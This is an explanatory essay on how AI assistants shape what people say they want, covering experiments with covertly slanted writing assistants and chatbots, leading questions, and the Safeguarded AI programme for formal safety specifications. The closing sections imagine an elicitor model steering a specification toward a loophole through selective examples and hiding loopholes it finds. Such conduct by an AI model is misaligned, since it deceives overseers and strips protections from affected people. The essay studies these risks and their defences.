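People also revise what they want when they see results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a study of nine experienced practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The practitioners graded lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets. They needed criteria to do this, but couldn't work them out without grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes in criteria "criteria drift."

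Some participants added criteria after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two at first rejected any list that contained anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. A formal specification written before the grading would therefore have included a postcondition that was too strict by their later standard.

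It is hard to tell whether these two discovered that they had never needed perfect lists or lowered their standard to suit the model. Shankar and colleagues observed that people adapted their criteria to the outputs they were reviewing, and doubt that there is always a fixed set of right answers for a tool to elicit. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also asks how much people's criteria really change and how much people are just reacting to the examples in front of them.

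Other cases look more like discovery. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases added the patient's age as a criterion after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. That fact doesn't depend on which cases the tool showed, although the participant might not have thought of it without them.

One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. This is also a problem for GATE's test, because if people stick to what they said in an interview to be consistent, the transcript will predict their decisions even if the idea came from the interview.

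### Shoppers who don't know what to ask for

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that an assistant should help people form preferences, because novices can't answer questions about features they have never heard of. A first-time hiker, for example, may not know that a boot's tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on. The paper's model of such users, CoPref, borrows three categories from economics.

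| Kind of feature | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | price | a question |
| Experience | a style they know they like only when they see it | examples |
| Credence | the choice between two unfamiliar fabrics | an explanation |

A study to check the model asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it shows that help leads people to answer, but not whether their answers are stable or would have been the same with different examples.

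The researchers then built CoShop, a test with 300 simulated shoppers looking for clothes, films or books. An assistant talks with each shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five products. It succeeds if the shopper picks the right one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. No assistant succeeded more than 56% of the time in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the full preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores have probably improved.

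The assistants asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained a technical feature without being asked. Their examples also tended to repeat features the shopper already knew about. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of those examples with complete catalogue entries, GPT-4.1-mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

In CoShop, each simulated shopper has a target product, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, and every preference they form matches that product. If the assistant explains two fabrics, the shopper always prefers the target's, however slanted the explanation is. Once formed, a preference never changes, which Saracay and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The benchmark therefore measures how well an assistant uncovers a fixed answer, and it can't detect an assistant that talks people into something else. Kim and colleagues built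 the same safeguard into DiscoverLLM, whose assistant can only bring out wishes that the simulated user was already disposed to have. The simulated shoppers in *AcCoRD* (2026) accept a substitute when a product isn't available, but their substitutes are also fixed in advance.

### When helping someone form a view is legitimate

Creating a preference can help someone, as when a shopper learns that boots come in different widths and then wants the right width. Not mentioning width would also influence the shopper, by leaving them to choose on price and colour. Saracay and colleagues add that people need this knowledge to judge the assistant's recommendations. In their simulations, fully informed shoppers picked the right product from the list more often than the assistant ranked it first.

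They require good help to supply what the person lacks, whether that is a question, an example or an explanation. This rules out pressure, but it isn't enough, because an assistant can steer people by choosing which features to explain, even if every explanation is true. Experiments with deliberately biased assistants test how strong this influence can be.

A stricter condition is that the new preference should serve something the person already valued. Joe Edelman, of the School for Social Design, outlines an interview to test this, with questions about what a person values and whether a particular choice expressed it. He doesn't claim that such interviews could be used at scale. The hiker would easily meet this condition, since they wanted comfortable feet before they had heard of boot widths. The two people who relaxed "all" to "most" would meet it if they needed the lists only for a rough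 count of which companies people mention, because the looser rule still serves that purpose, but not if they had simply got used to the model's mistakes.

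## How a model's suggestions change what people say they want

A biased AI assistant can change the views people express, even when it is only helping them write and most of them don't notice the bias. Researchers found this in experiments where they gave a model a hidden bias and then measured people's views. None of these experiments asked participants for a formal specification, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to specifications.

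### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw GPT-3's suggestions for continuing their sentences, and the model had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, depending on the group. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in favour, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

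Some of this was convenience, since people who wrote quickly were more affected. But participants using an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and their opinions also differed in a survey afterwards. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. A shift of 0.22 puts the average person in the group above about 59% of the people who wrote alone.

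Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed found its suggestions unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't record opinions before the task, but a follow-up by Williams-Ceci and others from the same team did. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the follow-up's two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. A slanted assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than a plain list of the same arguments did. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's words.

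In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about a topic such as fracking or the death penalty. Those who wrote with an assistant biased towards one side moved towards that side, while those without one didn't move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. The study measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade.

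### Conversations with and without a slant

A conversation about how to divide a budget is closer to a specification dialogue, because the person ends with a decision. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans each played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final one. The chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, had a hidden liberal or conservative slant, or no slant.

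| Average change in share of the budget (percentage points) | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias protected them. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

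The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but drew attention to different considerations. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. A model that asks clarifying questions also has to choose which considerations to bring up, even if nobody has told it to take a side.

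A model can shift people's opinions even when it isn't told to take a side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism has not gone far enough or has gone too far. Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" after talking to a model told to hold that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" after talking to one told to hold the opposite view. Those who talked to a model given no position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

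That last shift isn't necessarily a distortion, because people may have heard good arguments. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for the other side may be scarcer. They studied one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, so we can infer little about other models from the direction of the shift. But leaving out a deliberate slant doesn't guarantee a neutral conversation.

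Participants' impressions of the model did not reliably indicate how much it influenced them. The model flattered people or avoided challenging them in at least 87% of conversations in every group. When it did, people felt it was more aligned with them, but their opinions shifted no more than in other conversations.

### From opinions to specifications

These effects may be weaker when people specify software, because they usually know their own business better than they know covenant marriage, an obscure topic from another of Fisher and colleagues' tasks. A bad requirement also has practical consequences that a survey answer lacks, and ordinary specification tools aren't secretly instructed to favour one reading.

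Other differences suggest a stronger effect. Many people have no view on ties or empty lists until somebody asks, and if preferences often form during the answer, as Slovic's review suggests, the wording can influence them more. A specification also turns each answer into a fixed rule. As an illustration, suppose a dialogue covers ten undecided points and the model's suggestions change one answer in ten, roughly the difference in Jakesch and colleagues' survey. If the changes are independent, about 65% of people will end up with at least one different rule, so a small average effect could change most people's specifications.

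These effects probably run in the same direction for specifications, but their size may differ. It is also unclear which parts of a dialogue matter most. If a clinic manager wants software to offer cancelled appointments to patients on a waiting list, for example, a model can influence the specification through the questions it asks, the options it offers, the answer it shows first and the way it summarises what the manager said.

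### Which questions the model asks

The model asks how long patients should have to reply, and the manager says two hours. It never asks whether urgent cases should go first, so the software works through the list by date. The omission is easy to miss because the software correctly handles everything the model asked about.

A question can also contain an assumption. "After how many missed appointments should patients lose their place?" assumes that they should lose it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested questions of this kind on 200 people who had watched a silent video of a robbery. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail, such as a car dropping off robbers who had in fact arrived on foot.

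| How participants met the five false details | Remembered as true straight afterwards | Remembered as true a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also confirmed and elaborated on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The survey and the scripted chatbot didn't differ significantly, so the chat format itself did no clear harm. The questions were misleading in both, and confirming people's answers made the effect worse. Unlike a memory of a video, a manager's preference may have nothing to check it against. The researchers also wrote the false questions and told the chatbot to agree with people, so the 36.4% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary interview misleads people. However, models do ask such questions without being told to. Frantzi and colleagues found questions that assumed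 a premise in all their conditions, and more often when the model was defending "too far" than "not far enough".

Questions also influence what people check later. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, assistants broke requirements displayed on the screen. People accepted 60% of the faulty responses when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. The design can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of seeing one's answer reflected in the response, though the two usually occur together in real dialogue.

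### Which options it offers

Suppose the model does ask about priority, but offers only "longest wait first" and "most urgent first". The manager chooses urgency. She would have preferred a rule that also moves anyone to the front after a three-month wait, but the model didn't offer it. Similarly, one model's list of readings for the braking requirement left out duration.

None of these experiments varied a list of options for a specification. The writing-assistant experiments come closest. The assistants supplied sentences for one side, and people's posts and later opinions leaned towards that side even though they were free to write the other. Zheng and colleagues' clarifying questions each offered two options, with a benefit and a drawback for each, but the researchers didn't test whether a different pair would have led people to want something else.

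### Which answer comes first

If the model suggests a 24-hour deadline for replies, a manager with no firm view may keep it, but she might have kept a two-hour deadline just as readily.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search results to 2,004 people. AI summaries moved people's attitudes on public issues towards the summary's stance, and had a larger effect at the top of the page than in the middle. Position did not make this difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. So a prominent answer may change what people say about an issue more easily than what they decide, though a reply time the manager hardly cares about may be easier to change than a health decision.

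Simulated users may be unreliable for testing default settings. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested language models on a game from an earlier experiment with people, sometimes marking one choice as the default. If models are as sensitive to defaults as the title suggests, a simulated manager could accept a suggested setting that a real manager would change.

### How it summarises the answers

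The manager, thinking aloud, remarks that the clinic might skip patients who have missed two appointments. The model's summary turns this into a rule: "The system shall not offer appointments to patients who have missed two."

Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, tested almost exactly this change of wording. They gave postgraduate students 25 wishes for a health and fitness app and an hour to design it on paper. One version of the list called the wishes "ideas", with sentences such as "The system might measure calorie intake". Another called them "requirements" and replaced "might" with "shall". A second experiment compared the ideas with requirements sorted into five levels of priority. Two judges graded the anonymized, shuffled designs from 1 to 5.

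| | Participants in the experiment | Average originality | Average practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 42 | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| Requirements | 42 | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Ideas | 34 | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Prioritized requirements | 34 | 2.06 | 3.12 |

All four differences were statistically significant. In the first experiment, the effect on originality was a Cliff's delta of −0.49. This means that if we pick one design from each group at random, the "ideas" design is 49 percentage points more likely to be the more original of the two than the less original. Participants also rated the wishes as more important when the list called them requirements, which may be why they followed the wishes more closely.

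The participants were students, and each experiment used the same imperfect list for the same kind of app, so the effect could differ for experienced designers or safety software. The requirements also produced more practical designs, which a clinic may prefer. Mohanani and colleagues describe the result as framing, but "might" and "shall" mean different things, and a designer who treats "shall" as binding has read it correctly. The mistake happens earlier, when somebody writes "shall" for something a person only loosely wants.

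Formal languages make this mistake hard to avoid. A postcondition either includes a condition or leaves it out, so it can't express "might". Mohanani and colleagues suggest recording how important each wish is and how much evidence supports it. A dialogue could keep these notes beside the formula, so the manager's passing remark wouldn't become a rule without a follow-up question.

Models also change the tone of what they summarise. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or older models summarise product reviews and news interviews. The sentiment changed in about 22% of cases, mostly to or from neutral, with few complete reversals. Another model labelled the sentiment, so some of the changes may be labelling errors. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar shift in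 essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among people who had no AI.

A summary can also make a view firmer. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, a model condenses each participant's belief into one sentence, and the researchers measure how strongly the person believes that sentence. The researchers instruct the model to write an assertion that the person would agree with and to leave out the person's evidence. These instructions are a reasonable way to get something measurable, but in a specification dialogue they could remove the manager's "might" and still produce a sentence she would approve.

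### Remedies and their evidence

Since warnings failed, a remedy probably has to change the dialogue itself. The model could ask for the person's own answer before proposing anything. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw the answer of a biased AI. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and in only 0.3% where it agreed. Answering first doesn't stop people from adopting a model's answer, but it leaves a record of what they said before. The clinic's tool could show the manager that she first said two hours and later accepted 24, and ask which she wants. Asking first also has a drawback, because people can be wrong without help. Half of those who supplied their own output in the FirstMissing task were wrong.

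There is some indirect evidence for offering rival formulations. Assistants with opposite slants moved people in opposite directions, so showing both sides might cancel out some of the influence. But the experiments on slanted assistants had no group that saw both, and the results for models without a stance show that balance is hard to guarantee. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) describes an AI interviewer that can shuffle its questions and answer choices to deal with order effects. Shuffling doesn't protect the manager, who still sees only one order, but it would let a company with many users measure how much the order matters. For an individual, a tool could repeat the most important questions with the order reversed.

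A "none of these" option has almost no downside and is worth including, but it helps only if people notice a problem and are willing to object. Zheng and colleagues let participants request a change to any paragraph. In 24% of the cases where participants later said they had noticed the specific fault, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. Some may have decided that the fault didn't matter, or misremembered noticing it.

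A second model could act as a critic. It would be best suited to checking the summary, where it can compare each rule with the transcript and flag a "shall" that nobody said. It may be worse at detecting a missing question, because models can share tendencies. All four models that Alessa and colleagues tested changed the sentiment of reviews, most often from positive to neutral. A receptionist who knows the clinic would be more likely to ask about urgent patients. Zheng and colleagues suggest extra automatic checks on the topics an assistant's questions have covered, and a final question that prompts the user to revisit their requirements, but they haven't tested either.

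The most direct check would be to repeat the interview with another model and see whether it produces the same specification. Nobody appears to have done this. The nearest case is *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), where DeepSeek-R1 interviewed one group of people and DeepSeek-V4 interviewed a different group with the same instructions, because R1 had been withdrawn in between. Any difference between the interviews could therefore come from the people or from the models.

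This test would be more precise for formal specifications than for opinions, because software could search for a case on which the two resulting specifications disagree, as it does with distinguishing traces. For the clinic, the case might involve an urgent patient who joined the list yesterday and a routine patient who has waited four months, and the manager would say who should get the appointment.

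The second interview wouldn't be independent of the first, because she would remember her earlier answers. A week's delay might not be enough, since the false details in Chan and colleagues' experiment lasted at least that long. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning many managers to one model or the other for their first interview and comparing the two sets of specifications. If the sets differed consistently on who goes first, the choice of model would have influenced that part of the specification.

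## Safety specifications for powerful AI in the Safeguarded AI programme

One manager can decide what she wants from the clinic's waiting list, but some AI safety researchers hope to write specifications for AI systems that could affect everyone. Language models would help people state what those systems must not do. David Dalrymple proposed such a plan, the Open Agency Architecture, in 2022. It later led to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder.

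### From elicitors to a research programme

Kolly and Segerie describe the plan in four steps, in an explanation that Dalrymple proofread. First, language models combine scientific knowledge into a formal model of the world, which people check. Other language models, the "elicitors", then help people express their wishes in the formal language of that model. Next, an AI system learns a strategy inside the model, and software tries to prove that the strategy satisfies those wishes. Finally, people examine the result with other safety methods and deploy it for a limited time, such as a week.

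Most of the wishes are prohibitions, such as not increasing anyone's probability of dying. Dalrymple hopes a fairly short list would be enough to prevent catastrophe, even if it left out most of what people care about. He compares it to an 80-decibel limit, which protects people's hearing without anyone having to understand music. Kolly and Segerie think a partial list might be safe for a few weeks but risky for decades.

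Dalrymple suggested writing many of the prohibitions as rules against crossing boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. These rules would cover violence and pandemics, but they would probably be too strict for anyone who wanted the AI to cure cancer, because cancer grows inside the body and treating it would mean crossing the boundary.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the idea into a general framework with three parts:

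- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification within the world model.

In the strongest case, that evidence is a proof certificate, a mathematical object that simple software can check.

### A limit on harm compared with doing nothing

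*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

Suppose an AI planner can move a medicine between two hospitals, North and South. Doing nothing means keeping the current delivery schedule. The world model contains 1,000 equally likely versions of the coming week, which differ in demand and delays.

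| | Weeks in which North runs out | Weeks in which South runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Current schedule | 20 | 0 |
| The AI's plan | 0 | 10 |

One formal version of the limit compares the total risk:

P(shortage with the plan) − P(shortage with the current schedule) ≤ 0.001

The left side is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so the plan passes. Another version counts only the shortages that the plan causes:

P(a hospital runs out that would not have run out under the current schedule) ≤ 0.001

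Now the left side is 0.01, ten times the limit, and the plan fails. Both formulas fit the English sentence. The first is too loose for patients at South, who had a reliable supply until the AI took some of it. The second is too strict for a health minister who wants fewer shortages overall.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a causal definition of harm as a starting point. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of wellbeing and a different action would have left them better off. The definition doesn't set the default, so somebody has to choose it, and that choice affects what counts as harm. If the default is that patients get their medicine, moving the stock harms patients at South, but keeping the current schedule harms patients at North, so doing nothing isn't harmless either. If the default is what patients can expect in a region with frequent shortages,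 neither action counts as harm.

Once people have settled on a formula, the verifier needs a certificate. With 1,000 possible weeks, software can simply check them all. Real systems have far too many possible histories, so the certificate has to be compact. One kind on the programme's list, a supermartingale, gives every state of the world model a risk score that meets these conditions:

- The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every harmful state.
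- It is 0.001 at the start.
- Whatever the current state, the average score one step later is no higher than the score now.

If the plan is run many times and each run stops when it reaches harm, the average final score can't exceed 0.001. Each harmful run ends with a score of at least 1, so at most one run in 1,000 can end in harm. Finding such a score may take a powerful AI, but checking it only requires looking one step ahead from each state. For the second formula, each state must also record what the stock would have been under the current schedule, because the formula defines harm by comparing that with the actual stock.

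### Whether the world model is good enough

The certificate proves something about the world model. If none of the 1,000 weeks includes a broken refrigerator, the proof doesn't cover one.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules, and that the real world can rarely be represented that way. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these practical limits for decades, and concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

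*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names this essay and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. In the talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort working out the threats directly. A reader of Kolly and Segerie's explanation raised a similar concern about software, asking whether a world model must include every undiscovered security flaw in a computer if the AI must not tamper with that computer's display.

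Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof that covers n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001 per day, this is 99.3% for a week and 69% for a year, which is a good argument for approving plans only for short periods. But even over one week, the chance of an error in the model could be as high as 0.7%, seven times the 0.1% limit on harm that the certificate was supposed to establish. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which is hardest for events nobody thought of.

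Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to take control from humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. An AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that people can't read, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade off accuracy against readability.

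To avoid predicting human behaviour, the world model allows people to do anything within a certain range, and the proof has to hold for all of it. At the hospitals, for example, the model might allow pharmacists to order any amount up to their previous maximum. A wider range makes the proof safer, but fewer plans will pass. If the model allows pharmacists to hoard the whole supply, no plan can prevent shortages.

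Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage, but it doesn't show that proofs will provide strong guarantees soon, which is the claim Dickson disputes.

The best evidence for the approach comes from software, where the world model mostly describes a computer. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

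### What changed by May 2026

In its original 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and transport. Dalrymple, then its director, hoped that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check another AI's behaviour against a world model and a specification. The programme has since also moved towards software.

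In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that commercial models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine-learning abilities that the programme needed, but many of these now seemed likely to arrive anyway. He thought he would probably not have selected any team. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme, as its *Safeguarded AI* page confirms, and under Ammann's thesis the £18 million goes to tools for modelling and verification instead. Ammann, now the programme's director, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers looks less likely than before. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

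Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The people who run such a network can list most of the traffic they want to allow, so writing the specification is much closer to ordinary programming than writing a general rule against harm. Mistakes are still possible, as with the swapped fields in Philipp's SSH code, which nobody had specified. But the programme will no longer start by testing the hardest specifications, those for powerful AI acting in the wider world.

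The new thesis also lists authoring, elicitation and auditing as separate abilities. In authoring, people and AI write models and specifications together. Elicitation means helping people to state and reflect on their goals, including goals that they can't easily put into words or that several groups hold between them. Auditing means finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It makes sense to separate these abilities, because a tool could translate a stated rule perfectly and still fail to elicit the most important one. Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects that people will most need to check the specifications and the assumptions around them.

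The programme's stated aim is for specifications to be close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection". That requires endorsement, not just acceptance, from people who will mostly never see the formula, and it will be hard to tell whether the programme has achieved it. In its call for proposals on interfaces, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from the programme's own research teams. Such reviews can show whether a tool is pleasant and useful, but they may not show whether it helps people understand a specification. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment liked the English specifications best but understood them no better.

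### What the funded teams have built

The start-up HASH leads the work on how people and AI write and check specifications together. *Safeguarded AI*, by its chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), gives a tool named Brunch as an example. According to the tool's documentation, HASH's *Brunch*, an AI interviews the user about a rough project idea in phases covering its background, design, requirements and acceptance criteria. The result is a "structured specification", which is not necessarily a formal one. HASH created the project in March 2026, according to its public listing, and warned users that the tool was immature and not yet recommended for use.

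HASH has done more with ordinary interviews. ARIA reports that a HASH team spoke to more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Vilkinsons and HASH's chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, describe the difficulties in ARIA's *HASH* (2026), a June interview. A supply chain that people draw as ten steps may really have 50 steps and 20 branches. Much of the important knowledge exists only in experts' heads. Colleagues can also talk for some time before discovering they mean completely different things by "model" or "specification".

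UHURA, an interface project, is meant to give each user the right amount of detail. These lessons from practice are useful, but they don't show how often the finished models match what the experts meant.

Other teams work on the public's role. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a £3.4 million call for proposals, asked for ways to let representative groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks. ARIA chose six teams. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads one on combining people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on specifications developed through public deliberation. Joe Edelman, who proposed the interviews about whether a choice expresses a person's values, works with Ryan Lowe on better formal models of society.

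### Disagreement, vague harms and no answer key

Under the Open Agency Architecture, software would calculate how good each possible strategy is for each stakeholder and then select a bargain, whereas a programmer who asks for a function can decide alone what it should do. For example, suppose the two hospitals gain the following from two plans, compared with the current schedule, in invented units.

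| | North's gain | South's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Plan B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

A rule that maximises the total gain selects plan A. Nash bargaining, a standard rule in economics, maximises the product of the gains and selects plan B. Both rules are exact enough for a machine to apply, so formalising the problem doesn't remove the disagreement. Kolly and Segerie raise questions that come before the choice of rule, such as who counts as a stakeholder, who represents them and how much weight each should have. They ask, for instance, whether people not yet born should count.

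When a specification comes from a bargain, a person may endorse the procedure without endorsing the specification it produced. North's manager, for example, may consider plan B fair and still wish that everyone had chosen plan A. Asking each person "is this what you meant?" would then be the wrong test, since the result isn't exactly what anyone meant.

Some disagreements are about which risks are acceptable. In its 2024 call, ARIA asks for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which set how often accidents of each size may happen. One system might cause one death every year, and another might kill 100 people once a century. Both average one death a year, but many people would not consider them equally acceptable.

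Harm is also harder to define than the right output of a function. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. Even with all the facts, people would disagree about borderline cases.

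Specifications therefore tend to use something measurable in place of harm, and a powerful system may satisfy the measure while still causing harm. In the hospital example, the measurable event was running out of a medicine. A planner could satisfy either formula by locking one dose in each hospital's cupboard and never releasing it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues require every safety specification to be one that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. This reduces the incentive to exploit a bad measure, but locking away one dose would still satisfy either formula.

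A neural network could instead learn from examples what people count as harm, and the formula could refer to the network's output. This might capture more of what people mean by harm, but nobody could check the definition by reading the formula, because it would be inside the network.

Finally, nobody knows the correct specification for a general limit on harm, so researchers have nothing to compare a draft with and can't give a right answer to a simulated user. By contrast, Verina has a reference specification for each task, and the mathematicians who interpreted Erdős had his papers. Researchers could measure part of the process in small artificial worlds where people can see every consequence, but a specification that works there may still leave out something that matters only in the real world.

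### Steering by a model with something to gain

Language models would help write the specifications meant to restrain powerful AI, which could include the same models or their successors. A model with its own goals might therefore benefit from a loose specification, and it could get one without stating anything false.

Suppose the planner in the hospital example is also the elicitor, and would have more freedom under the first formula, which limits only the total risk. It asks people whether the plan should make shortages less likely overall, and everyone agrees. It then shows them ten weeks in which the plan prevents a shortage at North, and none in which South runs out. They approve the formula and the verifier proves that the plan meets it, but South loses its protection.

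The experiments on slanted writing assistants show that hidden framing can shift people's views, but researchers planted those slants, so the experiments don't measure how well a capable model could steer a specification for its own purposes. Such steering would probably be harder to catch than an accidental omission, which may well lie where a reviewer happens to look. A model that understands the review can put the gap where nobody will look, so we would learn little from its error rate in ordinary tests.

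### Which defences need an honest model

A small program can check the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that writes them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose going further by training the proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it act only through a theorem prover. It would then have little information about people and no practice in influencing them. This protection isn't available for an elicitor, because it has to talk to people and understand what they care about.

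The main defence for the specification itself is red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for its faults. In the Open Agency Architecture, some elicitors look for extreme situations in which every stated wish is satisfied and people are still unhappy. If one of them finds a week in which South runs out, software can confirm that the formula allows it, and South's manager can confirm that she objects. Neither step requires trusting the model. But if the model reports that it found nothing, this can't show that the specification is sound unless the model is honest, because it may have found a loophole and not reported it.

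Using several models helps only if they fail independently. Suppose each of three models would find and report a particular loophole 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they always fail together, that rises to 20%. If they all have the same reason to hide it, they may never report it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that AI could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. A solver can find such cases even if the model is dishonest, much as ARTEMIS finds traces that distinguish formulas. Given both versions of the hospital limit, the solver could produce a week in which South runs out. But it can't make this comparison if the model never writes the second version, so some candidates should come from people or from systems with no stake in the outcome.

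Public records provide another check. The original plan includes software that records every change to the world model and who approved it, and Ammann wants people to be able to trace where choices came from. Outsiders could then notice if a protection disappeared between two drafts. This works even if the AI is dishonest, but it depends on readers understanding what they see, which the capture-the-flag participants often did not.

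Other measures limit the damage from a loophole that everyone missed. Approval can expire after a week, monitors can check whether the world still behaves as the model predicts, and a simpler backup system can take over if it doesn't. At the hospitals, people could correct the formula after the first shortage at South. These measures help much less against sudden, irreversible harm, which worries the programme's founders most.

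The defences therefore reduce the need for honest models but don't remove it. Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions, writing that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and asking whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Until this is known, it would be unwise to let models do all the searching for loopholes. South's manager has a reason to ask what happens to her hospital, and she should be able to query the solver herself.
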